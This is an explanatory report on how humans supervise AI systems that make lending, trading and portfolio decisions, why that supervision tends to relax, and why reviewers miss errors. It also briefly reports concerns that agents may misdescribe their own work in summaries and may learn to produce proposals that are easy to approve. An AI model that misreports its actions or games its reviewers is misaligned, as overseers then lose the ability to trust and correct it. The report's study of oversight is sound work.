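# Human supervision of AI investment and lending decisions, and the move to AI-only execution

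## Tactical decisions in finance and the degrees of human supervision

Banks, lenders, brokers and fund managers use AI to recommend individual financial decisions and sometimes to carry them out. A system may score a loan application and approve it, sell a block of shares, or move a pension portfolio back towards its target mix. A human supervisor may approve each decision before it takes effect, watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, or set limits beforehand and check the results later. How much supervision a firm needs depends on the decision and on what the human adds to it.

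The decisions at issue are tactical, which means each is a single or short-horizon decision, such as one trade, one rebalancing or one loan approval, made within a mandate that someone else has set. Strategic decisions set that mandate, which covers objectives, risk appetite, markets and credit policy. The distinction does not depend on size. A pension fund's order to sell $500 million of bonds is tactical if the fund's policy already calls for the sale. A lender's choice to lower its minimum credit score by five points moves no money that day, but it is strategic because it changes credit policy.

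Tactical decisions mostly come in large numbers, with a clear objective and a result that someone can eventually measure. A learning system needs all three, and rare decisions give it much less to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that financial crises are hard for machine learning because they are infrequent and unlike one another. But some tactical decisions are also very unusual, such as an order to sell shares on the worst day of a decade.

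The line between strategic and tactical decisions is also not always clear. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose score *s* is at least *c*. The credit committee's choice of *c* is strategic, and comparing one applicant's *s* with *c* is tactical. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes a credit experiment in which a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold, so the new model no longer reproduced the original denial. Nobody had changed *c*, but the refresh had in effect changed the lender's policy for that applicant and presumably for others near the threshold. It therefore seems better to treat replacing a model as a strategic decision. Han argues similarly, though for different reasons, that a firm should reauthorise a system whenever its underlying model materially changes.

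### Rules, models and agents

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the history of financial automation into three stages, each with a typical system. The first stage automated rules, the second predictions, and the third whole workflows.

A trading algorithm, in the older sense, is a program that follows only explicit instructions written by a programmer. It might split an order for 200,000 shares into small pieces over an afternoon to move the price less, and pause if trading conditions worsen past a set threshold.

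A credit-scoring model uses data on past loans to produce a number that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. To turn that number into a lending decision, the lender must either apply a rule to it or give it to a loan officer.

A language-model agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with tools and a goal. Han says these agents break the goal into tasks, use outside software and data, keep track of earlier steps and revise their plans as they go. An agent with access to a broker's order system can trade.

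Firms combine all of these, and an agent may consult a scoring model and then pass its order to a conventional execution algorithm. The type of system does not determine how closely people supervise it. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes trade execution agents in *Types of AI Agents* as operating "with varying levels of human oversight". An agent may only draft a memo, while a stop-loss order, one of the simplest rules in finance, sells shares even when the owner is not watching.

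### One loan and one trade

When a person applies online for a $10,000 loan, the lender first gathers their stated income, a credit report and proof of identity. A clerk can check the documents, though software increasingly does this too. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report from a US company whose platform connects borrowers with banks and investors, lists income and identity verification and fraud detection among the tasks of the company's AI models. Next, the model produces a score. A human can correct a wrong input at this point but can add little to the calculation.

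The lender then applies its credit policy to the score and approves, declines or offers terms. This is the main step for human supervision, where a person, traditionally an underwriter, can accept the model's proposal or override it. Someone can still hold the payment before the money leaves. After that, people can only review decisions by auditing samples, answering complaints and explaining denials.

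The lender that makes a loan may not keep it. In the first half of 2026, institutional investors bought 61% of the loan principal on Upstart's marketplace, partner banks and credit unions kept or bought 31%, and Upstart held 8%. Those who bear most of the loss from a bad approval may therefore have had no chance to stop it.

A trade passes through similar stages, which Gong divides into layers. The system takes in prices, company filings, news and the firm's own positions, and forms forecasts. It turns these into what Gong calls a decision object, a proposed trade together with, for example, a confidence score, a risk estimate and an explanation. A portfolio manager can approve or reject the proposal. In the last layer, the order passes through limits and approval checks on its way to the exchange, and a trader can watch it fill and cancel any unfilled part.

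Once the exchange has matched the order, the firm is bound. In the United States, settlement, the swap of shares for cash, follows one business day later, but the firm cannot back out in the meantime. Exchanges cancel some trades as obvious errors, but this is rare, and otherwise the only remedy for a bad purchase is to sell at the market price. A trader's last chance to intervene may therefore come milliseconds after the decision, whereas a loan officer's can come hours or days after it.

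Gong has a compact way of writing down where supervision sits. Let *D* be the decision object that a firm's system produces and *q* the action that reaches the market. Then

*q* = Λ(*D*; *A*, *S*),

where *A*, between 0 and 1, is the depth of the system's autonomy and *S*, on the same scale, is the firm's capacity to observe and control it. Λ stands for everything between proposal and action: approvals, limits, checks. The model is a stylised one that nobody has fitted to data, but the separation is useful. Two firms can run identical software, receive the same *D*, and send quite different orders. To ask how well humans supervise an AI system is to ask about Λ.

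### Four degrees of supervision

At the lowest degree of autonomy the system advises. It supplies information or a recommendation, and a person decides and acts.

At the next degree, the AI prepares each decision but can carry it out only after a human has approved it. This is usually called "human in the loop."

A system acts under watch (human on the loop) when it acts by itself within set limits while a human watches and can intervene.

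Finally, in AI-only execution, the AI acts alone. No human approves or watches individual decisions. People only set the mandate and limits and review the results afterwards.

Writers divide the degrees of supervision differently. Daníelsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, uses "in the loop" for an arrangement in which AI assists and a human makes all the decisions, which covers both advice and approval. Han has four levels (assist, recommend, act with approval, act autonomously), but none for a system that acts while a person watches and can stop it, as on a trading desk with a person at the stop button. The table adds this level and merges Han's first two, since both leave the decision with a person.

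| | Advise | Act with approval | Act under watch | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Retrieves credit data or recommends terms; an officer decides | Issues terms once an officer has approved them | Issues terms while an officer follows the cases and can hold a payment | Approves, denies or prices; staff review samples and defaults later |
| Portfolio management | Recommends an allocation; a manager decides | Carries out a rebalancing that the manager has approved | Rebalances within limits while the manager watches and can halt it | Rebalances within the mandate; the manager reviews results later |
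| Trading | Retrieves market data or proposes trades; a trader decides | Submits orders that a trader has approved | Executes and adapts orders while a trader watches and can cancel | Executes and adapts orders; the desk reviews the trades later |

Two questions usually identify the degree of supervision in a real arrangement. The first is whether the system's next decision would still take effect if the human walked away from the desk. If it would not, the system is advising or acting with approval. If it would, the second question is whether anyone could have seen the decision in time to change it. If someone could have, the arrangement is action under watch. Otherwise, it is AI-only execution. Daníelsson judges that humans are still largely in the loop in many domains of finance, with movement towards being on the loop. A handover occurs when a firm moves a class of decisions to a lighter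 degree of supervision.

AI-only execution differs from fixed-rule automation, even though both can run without a human. A fund may have a standing rule to sell shares whenever they exceed 62% of the portfolio, and no human takes part in the sale. Whoever wrote the rule could have worked out every sale in advance, given the prices. With a complex learned model or an agent, people generally have to run the system to find out what it will do. The human who sets the mandate has therefore decided less in advance, which makes the limits on the system more important.

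Human approval without real review can also resemble AI-only execution. Suppose a loan officer clicks "approve" on 300 loans an hour, or one every twelve seconds. A human is formally in the loop, since no loan goes out without the click, but the lender issues exactly the loans that the system proposed. The cause may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or the officer's quota. This is still different from AI-only execution, because a firm that has openly removed human approval may have added other controls, while a firm with an inattentive approver believes that the approver is already a control.

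### The autopilot comparison

An AI that acts under human watch can be compared to an aircraft's autopilot. An autopilot holds a heading, altitude and speed, follows a route the crew has entered, and can land if the aircraft and runway are suitable. The pilots choose the destination and the settings, decide whether to divert, and must monitor the flight. They can also disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. The comparison captures the division of labour in finance fairly well, because the mandate corresponds to the destination and tactical decisions correspond to the small corrections along the way.

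It does less well on what happens when the system acts. An autopilot's corrections alter the aircraft's motion, but engineers know how the aircraft will respond and can test it. In a market the response comes from other traders. Gong adds up the actions of all participants, each weighted by its trading capacity, into a total *Q*, and makes the next price depend on it:

*P*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*P*ₜ, *Q*ₜ, *X*ₜ),

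where *X* is the state of the market, including news. The system's own sale thus helps to set the price that it will read a moment later. If it treats a falling price as a reason to sell, it may sell again because of what it has just done. And *F* is not something that a firm can look up. Daníelsson notes that the way market participants react stays hidden until stress arrives.

The situation a human takes over also differs between flying and trading. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot in cruise normally has a stable aircraft and some time to think. A trader who halts a trading system still owns its positions, and their value keeps changing. If the system had bought only one side of a hedge (a pair of trades meant to offset each other), halting it leaves the firm exposed. Daníelsson adds that firms may come to depend on an AI system so heavily that shutting it down does more damage than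 letting it run. Consumer lending is much closer to flying in this respect, because a loan application can wait until morning and the worst likely outcome is a lost customer.

Trading and lending also differ in how quickly decisions take effect and results appear. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, expects AI systems in a market shock to process the news within seconds and adjust positions faster than any human could. A person watching them would see what had happened only when it was too late to change it. In lending, the results of a decision take much longer to appear. In mid-2026 Upstart was forecasting that personal loans made from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and again in the fourth quarter of 2024, would fall short of their target returns. The economy, as well as the models, may account for part of that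 shortfall. Either way, an officer watching the approvals would have had no measure that showed the shortfall at the time.

### Two hard cases

The degree of human supervision should be assessed separately for each class of decisions, including when judging whether execution is AI-only. Suppose a lender's model decides 90% of applications and refers the rest to an underwriter. The model acts alone on the 90%, provided that nobody follows those cases as they go through. On the referred 10%, it acts with approval if it attaches a decision that the underwriter can accept, and it only advises if it passes on the file without one.

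The underwriter sees only the applications that the referral rule selects. If that rule depends on the model's own confidence, the underwriter never sees the mistakes the model makes confidently. Even an excellent underwriter provides no check on the nine in ten applications that are not referred. Writing the referral rule is therefore a strategic decision, and probably a more important one than any the underwriter will make in a given week.

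Upstart comes close to this case. It reports that 91% of the loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 were "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart". This figure counts only loans, so it excludes applicants who were turned away. A lender could report the same percentage whether a person reviewed every proposed denial or the model denied applicants on its own. "Intervention" might also include a clerk checking a pay slip without taking part in the credit decision. The law has its own tests for a "solely automated" decision, which may not match Upstart's count or the definitions above.

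The second case is a brokerage agent whose owner has switched off trade approval. *Put institutional power to work*, a page from the US broker Robinhood about its trading agents, describes a dedicated account and a default setting that requires the owner to approve each trade. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for a pre-release test among its employees, an agent with this setting off may submit trades without further review. Scheduled tasks can run as often as every minute and keep trading until the owner pauses or deletes them.

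When Robinhood (2026) launched agentic trading, it promised a notification for every trade, a live activity feed and a button to disconnect the agent. If the strategy is slow and the owner is watching the screen, the arrangement has a human on the loop. When the owner goes into a meeting, it becomes AI-only execution, though no setting has changed and no one has decided to hand over control. Robinhood makes customers responsible for monitoring the agent, but that does not ensure that anyone is watching, and the company also warns that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. Even an alert owner may be too late, because under the test terms switching approval back on blocks new instructions but does not cancel orders the broker has already received. It is safer to classify such an arrangement by the times when no one is watching, which makes it AI-only execution.

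This owner may also have delegated more than tactical decisions. Robinhood tells customers that an agent can define strategies based on their investing and trading goals. Someone who asks for growth and leaves the rest to the agent has delegated part of the mandate, and the firmest remaining limit may be the amount of money in the account.

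## Why supervision is expected to relax as trust grows

A brokerage customer can switch off trade approval in a moment. Banks and fund managers move more slowly, and they often promise that a human will always stay in the loop. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada doubt such promises. Their argument, which runs through several papers, has three premises and a conclusion:

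1. People come to trust an AI system by watching it do well at simple, repeated tasks.
2. They treat that success as a reason to give it harder and more important tasks.
3. A firm that keeps humans in the loop is slower, and pays more, than a competitor that does not.
4. So a promise always to keep a human in the loop is not credible.

The first two premises come from *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023). The paper says that people may review the AI's advice at first but accept it once they have seen it suggest the right thing many times, and that senior managers welcome a system that matches their staff at a much lower cost. The third premise comes from *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024), which argues that human experts cannot effectively oversee a system running at machine speed, and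 that in competitive markets the firms that take humans out of the loop can gain an advantage.

Daníelsson argues that the promises usually lack credibility so long as AI delivers significant savings in cost and efficiency. This is a prediction about what firms will do under that condition, not a recommendation, since both economists fear AI wrong-way risk, the danger that AI is least reliable when the decision matters most.

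### Seeing that a system works

The first premise depends on people being able to recognise success. In consumer lending they eventually can, because borrowers repay or default. Investment results depend far more on luck. Suppose a strategy truly beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. After *n* years the standard error of its average result is 10/√*n* points, so the advantage reaches two standard errors only after 100 years. A fund manager who comes to trust such a system after three good years does so on little evidence.

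Order execution is easier to judge because a desk may send thousands of orders a month and can compare each price with the market price at the time. The premise is therefore most plausible for tactical decisions with quick, measurable results, and much less plausible for picking investments.

### The Peter principle

Danielsson and Uthemann compare the second premise to the Peter principle, Laurence Peter's half-serious rule that organisations promote people who do their jobs well until they reach jobs they cannot do, where they tend to stay. Institutions might likewise give an AI system increasingly critical roles until its capabilities no longer match the work.

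The analogy is imperfect. Firms promote people partly to reward them and find it awkward to demote them, and a promoted employee leaves the old job. None of this applies to software. A lender can keep a model on small loans indefinitely while trying a copy on larger ones, and can withdraw the copy if it fails. The principle applies only to the extent that a firm is tempted to save money by using a tool it already has.

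There is also a statistical explanation of the principle among people, which the economist Edward Lazear gives in *The Peter Principle* (2003). Write an employee's measured performance as

*y* = *a* + *e*,

where *a* is lasting ability and *e* is luck. A firm that promotes everyone whose *y* exceeds some standard will, on average, pick people who have been lucky. Their luck does not follow them, so their performance falls after promotion even if the new job is no harder.

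This effect should be smaller for an AI system with a long record. If a system is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 6.7 percentage points after 20 decisions and 0.2 points after 20,000, so luck barely affects the longer record. Luck matters more if the decisions share a cause of error, as 20,000 loans made in the same boom do. But the record measures *a* on the old task, and the new task may require a different ability, which more data from the old task would not measure.

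A firm could respond by limiting the system to tasks on which the firm has evidence of its performance. The second premise would then no longer hold, but some of the danger would remain. A system that executes share orders in calm markets will face a much harder job on the worst day of a decade, even if the firm never gives it a new task.

### Speed, cost and the promise

A model in the 2024 paper shows how much speed is worth in a market shock. Each trader decides whether to stay or to run by selling or withdrawing money. A trader who runs successfully gets a payoff of 0, and a trader who stays through a crisis loses *c*. AI agents who run always succeed, but humans succeed only with probability *p*, which is less than 1. A trader who tries to run and fails gets the same payoff as one who stayed. In a crisis, a human who runs therefore loses (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and an AI agent who runs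 loses nothing. If *c* is $10 million and *p* is 0.8, the human's slowness costs $2 million on average.

That is only one side of the account, because a human reviewer may also prevent losses. Let *w* be the cost of the reviewer's time on an average decision, *d* the cost of the delay, and *h* the loss that review prevents. A profit-seeking firm gains from dropping approval only if

*w* + *d* > *h*.

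In their third premise, Danielsson and Uthemann in effect assume that *h* is small. If reviewers catch expensive mistakes, competition will favour the firms that keep their reviewers. In consumer lending, *d* is often modest, so most of the pressure to drop reviewers must come from wages.

The wages in this inequality appear in a firm's accounts every month, but no record shows the losses that reviewers prevent. A firm may therefore hand decisions over to the AI prematurely, by dropping approval while *h* is still the larger side.

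Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if nothing outside the firm makes it keep its promise. Danielsson and Uthemann cite computers landing aeroplanes as a technology that people learned to trust. Yet airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit because aviation rules require it. The rules bind every airline, so none loses business to a rival by complying. Cultural, political and legal obstacles can also last a long time, and Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, themselves thought that these, rather than the technology, stood in the way of AI running banks' risk management and supervision.

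World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* argues, more pessimistically, that banks that deploy AI force their competitors to follow, and that supervisors can only accept it. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a supervisor who can bind all the competitors at once removes much of the pressure to follow, at least within one country.

A firm may also keep its promise to have a human in the loop while supervision disappears. A loan officer who approves 300 loans an hour is still in the loop, but has only 12 seconds to review each one. So the prediction should be about whether anyone reviews the decisions, which outsiders will find much harder to observe than whether a human has to click to approve them.

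### An adviser nobody can check

Danielsson and Uthemann warn that it may be wishful thinking to expect humans to keep control by letting AI advise but never decide. They are writing about financial authorities, such as central banks, but the reasoning also applies to firms. As people come to depend on the system, it becomes their main source of advice, and they have no other analysis to compare it with. It may base its recommendation on an internal model of the financial system that its operators cannot understand. It may also offer them one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous, in which case the system has in effect made the decision, even though a human is free to choose.

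This can happen only if the human has no independent way to check the advice and no acceptable way to decline it. Many tactical decisions do not meet those conditions. A loan officer can compare a stated income with a pay slip, and a portfolio manager can consult a second model or not trade. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities take advice from several vendors on important questions, which would be pointless if the advice could not be checked.

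In the 2019 paper, however, Danielsson and colleagues argue that the longer an AI system successfully runs some function, the further it moves from human understanding and the more its operators must rely on trust. By contrast, they note, an employer can ask a policymaker about hypothetical situations before hiring her. One can now put the same questions to a language model, but its answers may not predict what it will do. Danielsson also warns that the explanations AI gives after the fact are partial and often incorrect, so asking a system to defend its recommendation is a weak check when used alone.

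### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system. A system is trustworthy if it does the task well enough to deserve their reliance. Danielsson and Uthemann's argument explains why trust would grow whether or not the system becomes more trustworthy.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's capabilities on the task at hand. The idea comes from research on how people work with machines, and Lee and See (2004) describe it in *Trust in Automation*. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, while those who trust it too little do by hand what it would do better. Lee and See also stress that people should distinguish between a system's functions, and between the situations in which it operates, when deciding how much to trust it.

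An average can hide these differences. Suppose a lending model makes the right decision on 99% of applicants with regular salaries and 70% of the self-employed, and salaried applicants make up 95% of the total. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.9755,

or about 98%. A manager who relies on that figure and hands over a new line of loans for the self-employed will get 70%. The manager's trust rests on a true number, but it is badly calibrated for the new task.

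People can also err in the other direction. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports experiments in which participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and were paid according to the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. Participants who had first watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it than those who had not, because they had seen it make mistakes. This held even when they had also seen it beat the human. The finding complicates the first premise, because people who watch a system succeed a thousand times will usually also see it fail a few times, and the failures may affect their trust more than the successes do.

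*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Those who could move a forecast by only two percentile points accepted the model about as readily as those who could move it by ten.

So a right to override makes people more comfortable with a system, whether or not they use the right well. Loan officers may accept a model sooner if their bank promises them the final decision, and that promise may therefore speed up the handover to AI that Danielsson and Uthemann predict.

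It is less clear how far algorithm aversion keeps a firm from trusting a model too much. The participants in these experiments saw individual errors, but an executive deciding whether to remove human approval is more likely to see an average default rate and a wage bill. The loan officer who remembers the model's strangest mistakes may not be consulted.

### Earlier handovers

Finance has made handovers of this kind before, and consumer credit scoring is the oldest of the main examples. Fair, Isaac and Company began selling scoring systems to US lenders in the late 1950s. Over the following decades, lenders moved routine decisions on cards and small loans from officers to scores. They had many similar applications and could see within a few years who had repaid. Credit bureaus gave them borrowers' histories in a standard form. US rules against lending discrimination later described what made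 a scoring system statistically sound, so lenders knew what they had to build.

Automated underwriting came to mortgages later, in the mid-1990s, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy many American mortgages from lenders, introduced their own systems. These either approved an application or referred it to a human underwriter. The companies had performance data on a very large number of loans from many lenders and, more importantly, set the standards for the loans they would buy. A small lender did not need to study the model, since the likely buyer of the loan had built it.

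Stockbrokers' execution algorithms spread as exchanges became electronic. When US share prices moved from fractions to cents in 2001, fewer shares tended to be on offer at each price, and splitting a large order by hand took more work. A client could judge the algorithm by comparing its average price with a benchmark, such as the day's average trade price weighted by volume. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* reports that the proportion of share trading done by algorithms on India's National Stock Exchange rose from 17% in the 2011 financial year to 50% in 2025. That figure is second-hand and does not show how many of those orders a person was watching.

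These cases support the first premise quite well. The tasks were narrow and repeated, their results were measurable, and trust followed. The cases also support the third premise, since cost and speed were the motives in all of them.

The second premise has less support. Execution algorithms became excellent at splitting orders, but firms did not then use them to choose the shares. Lenders did extend credit scores from cards and small loans to mortgages, which are larger and longer commitments, but that took decades and required new data on mortgage defaults. In each case, people built or tested a system for the new task. If firms treat language-model agents differently, it will probably be because one agent can attempt almost any task without anyone building a new model.

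### How much authority firms have given AI

The best official figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulators, published in November 2024. It found that 55% of firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey counts uses, not decisions, so a model that decides a million loan applications counts the same as one that sorts a small office's email. The share of decisions that AI makes alone could therefore be far above 2%.

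Surveys show that many investors use AI but few delegate decisions to it. In 2023, Bloomberg's *Quants With $23 Trillion See AI Takeover Even as They Hold Back* reported that 9% of the systematic investors surveyed by the fund manager Invesco used AI extensively and 38% used it to a limited extent. By February 2026, 55% of asset managers told the consultancy Mercer that they had integrated AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, according to The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the figures do not form a trend, and the 55% could include firms that use AI only for research. In capital markets more broadly, The ValueExchange found that relatively few firms had given AI the authority to act independently, according to Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy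 Remains Limited*.

In the summer of 2026, Ai Funds launched an exchange-traded fund managed by its own AI agent. The company's chief executive, Tal Schwartz, told The Daily Upside that the AI makes the investment decisions rather than just helping a portfolio manager. In the same article, Don Cody, the founder of Global Macro Asset Management, said that AI had changed the hours his firm spends on research but not its investment judgment. He expected it to be "a while" before the firm handed over completely to AI.

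### Retail brokers in 2026

Brokers for individual investors moved much faster. Robinhood requires customers' approval by default, but they can switch that off. Its earlier beta for outside agents, such as Anthropic's Claude, was looser still. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes an agent that could buy and sell without asking first. Webull also lets customers connect agents that trade by themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, offers agents access to crypto, derivatives and US shares. Scalable Capital, a German broker, requires the customer's approval.

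Moomoo, a trading platform, introduced agentic trading in April 2026. Neil McDonald, its US chief executive, estimated that agents could account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, though he was forecasting use of a product his company sells. At the crypto exchange Binance, the measured share of automated trades was only 3.14% of volume in the week ending October 19, 2026, according to figures from Binance's research arm published in The Block's *Binance Intelligence*. But more than half of the prompts to Binance's AI service asked the agent to build and run a strategy rather than recommend a trade, so many of these customers apparently wanted to delegate from the start.

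This fits Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction but not their explanation of how it would happen. The brokers offered autonomy at or near launch, before agents had built a long record on simple tasks, and left customers to decide on the handover with little evidence. One young investor told the Wall Street Journal that his agent had turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months, with a return of more than 500% on one options trade, and that he was thinking about letting it manage the rest of his portfolio. His reasoning follows the second premise, but the agent's record may be largely luck. Brokers also have less reason to insist on approval when their customers bear the losses.

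### Professional trading desks

Professionals have been much more cautious. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, from May 2026, found that large firms used language models for many tasks but that "human in the loop" was still the motto for trading real money. It described Alpha Arena, four contests in which eight leading models each received $10,000 per contest to trade US technology shares for two weeks. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same prompt, one model placed 158 trades and another 1,418.

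Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, and developers have since released newer models. But if the results are even roughly right, these systems had not performed well. The professionals' caution is therefore not evidence against Danielsson and Uthemann's argument, which starts from a system that does perform well.

In November 2026 professional traders said that agentic traders were "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). Traders have an obvious interest in saying this, but their point about relationships is a serious one. A speaker quoted in The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress* described a disruption in which electronic trading disengages and the newer firms willing to buy and sell disappear. A fund then depends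 on whether a bank's trader will pick up the phone, and an AI system's good record on routine trades does not help the fund.

Even so, agents have begun to do some of the negotiating. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reports that Bank of New York Mellon and Microsoft had their agents negotiate the price of a US Treasury trade. Microsoft's treasury department told its agent which terms were acceptable, the bank's software limited what the agents could do and with whom, and humans approved the final deal. The bank plans to extend its tests to other negotiated business, such as foreign-exchange payments and collateral terms.

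Danielsson and Uthemann give no date, so "a long way off" does not contradict them. Better evidence against their view would be many trading desks where an AI system had matched the traders for years at a lower cost, no law required approval, and the firm still paid people to review each trade properly. For now, there are at least signs of pressure to cut costs. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, one markets executive asks whether firms will want to replace ten traders with eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager to supervise. That desk would still have a human on the loop, but one person would supervise work that ten people used to do.

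## Whether a human reviewer can catch the system's errors

A risk manager who supervises eight trading agents, or a loan officer who must approve every loan, protects the firm only if they can recognise a bad decision and stop it. Their ability to do this depends partly on the job the firm has given them and partly on how people behave when they check a machine that is usually right.

### What a reviewer needs

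To review a decision effectively, a person needs information that the AI lacks, or at least an independent way to check its output. They also need enough time, the skill to judge the case, the authority to refuse, and a job in which refusing carries no penalty. For example, an underwriter reviewing a proposed $10,000 loan can phone the applicant's employer, which the model cannot do. She has fifteen minutes and years of experience, and she can decline the loan without asking anyone or losing a bonus. If she saw only the model's score and proposal, her experience would be of little use because she would have nothing to compare them with.

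Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer needs power over the outcome, knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and intentions that fit the role. They also warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that everyone ignores.

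Meeting these conditions does not guarantee good review. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the better test when a firm can measure those effects, but a firm can check the conditions before anything has gone wrong.

A lender can require a loan officer to sign off on the system's decisions even when she is in no position to catch its errors. An officer who approves a loan every twelve seconds has no time to review it. She may also see only the score, have no underwriting experience, need a manager's permission to refuse a loan, and earn a bonus based on loan volume.

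The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two real cases that came close to this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

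People in such a position may also feel less responsible for what happens. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can affect even a reviewer who has everything on the list. Someone who sees the machine's answer first tends to start from it and look less hard for evidence against it. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations do not reliably help. In another study the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for hypothetical patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation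 came with a simple, readable explanation.

Reviewers also tend to pay less attention as errors become rare. If an officer reviews 40 loans a day and the model is wrong 2% of the time, she will receive a bad proposal about every 1.25 working days. If the model is wrong 0.1% of the time, she will receive one about every 25 working days, and her careful checks in between will only confirm that the model was right. She has some reason to relax, since a check is worth less when there are fewer errors to find. But she cannot see the error rate she is adjusting to until borrowers default.

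In fast markets, decisions take effect too quickly for anyone to review them, and *Illusion of Control*, a paper on generative AI in finance, recommends automated limits instead of human review. Slower decisions by AI agents can also be hard to review, because each one may involve more steps than a reviewer has time to check. A portfolio agent, for example, might run dozens of searches and calculations before it proposes one rebalancing. A manager with two minutes to review the proposal will read only the agent's own summary, which may misdescribe what it did.

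Reviewers can also lose the skill that review requires. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that automating industrial plants might expand the problems with human operators rather than remove them. She called it an "impossible task" for operators to check that an automatic system is working properly when it was installed because it does the job better than they do. Operators also get less practice at the job, yet must take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest.

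In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper, and much of its evidence on skill comes from users' own reports and from tasks such as essay writing, so it does not show how quickly an underwriter's judgment would decline. Mitchell et al. also worry about beginners. This may be the more serious problem for a lender, because a junior underwriter who has only ever approved a model's proposals may never develop the judgment the job requires.

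When reviewers stop paying attention, they override fewer decisions, which can look like success to a manager because the override rate would also fall if the model had improved. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat such approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, their systems may become better at producing proposals that are easy to approve.

### Experiments on overseers

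Few experiments measure how many errors a reviewer catches when nothing signals that an error is there. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks; in two it contained an error that automatic tests exposed, and in two it contained an error that the tests missed. The instructions said that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

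The participants caught 28 of 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners caught 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that a firm should choose reviewers who know the underlying work.

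There was also some evidence that vigilance fades quickly. Participants caught 12 of the 24 hidden errors that came right after they saw the agent visibly fail, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are very small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

An error rate of two tasks in three is far higher than a loan officer would ever see, so 39% may be optimistic for routine lending. But many loan officers know their work better than these participants knew programming.

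*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a much larger experiment that dealt directly with hiring and lending. The researchers first had 528 people act as applicants. These people added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they received a loan, the loan tripled, and they decided how much to send back. The researchers then trained models to predict how well an applicant would do.

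The researchers then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

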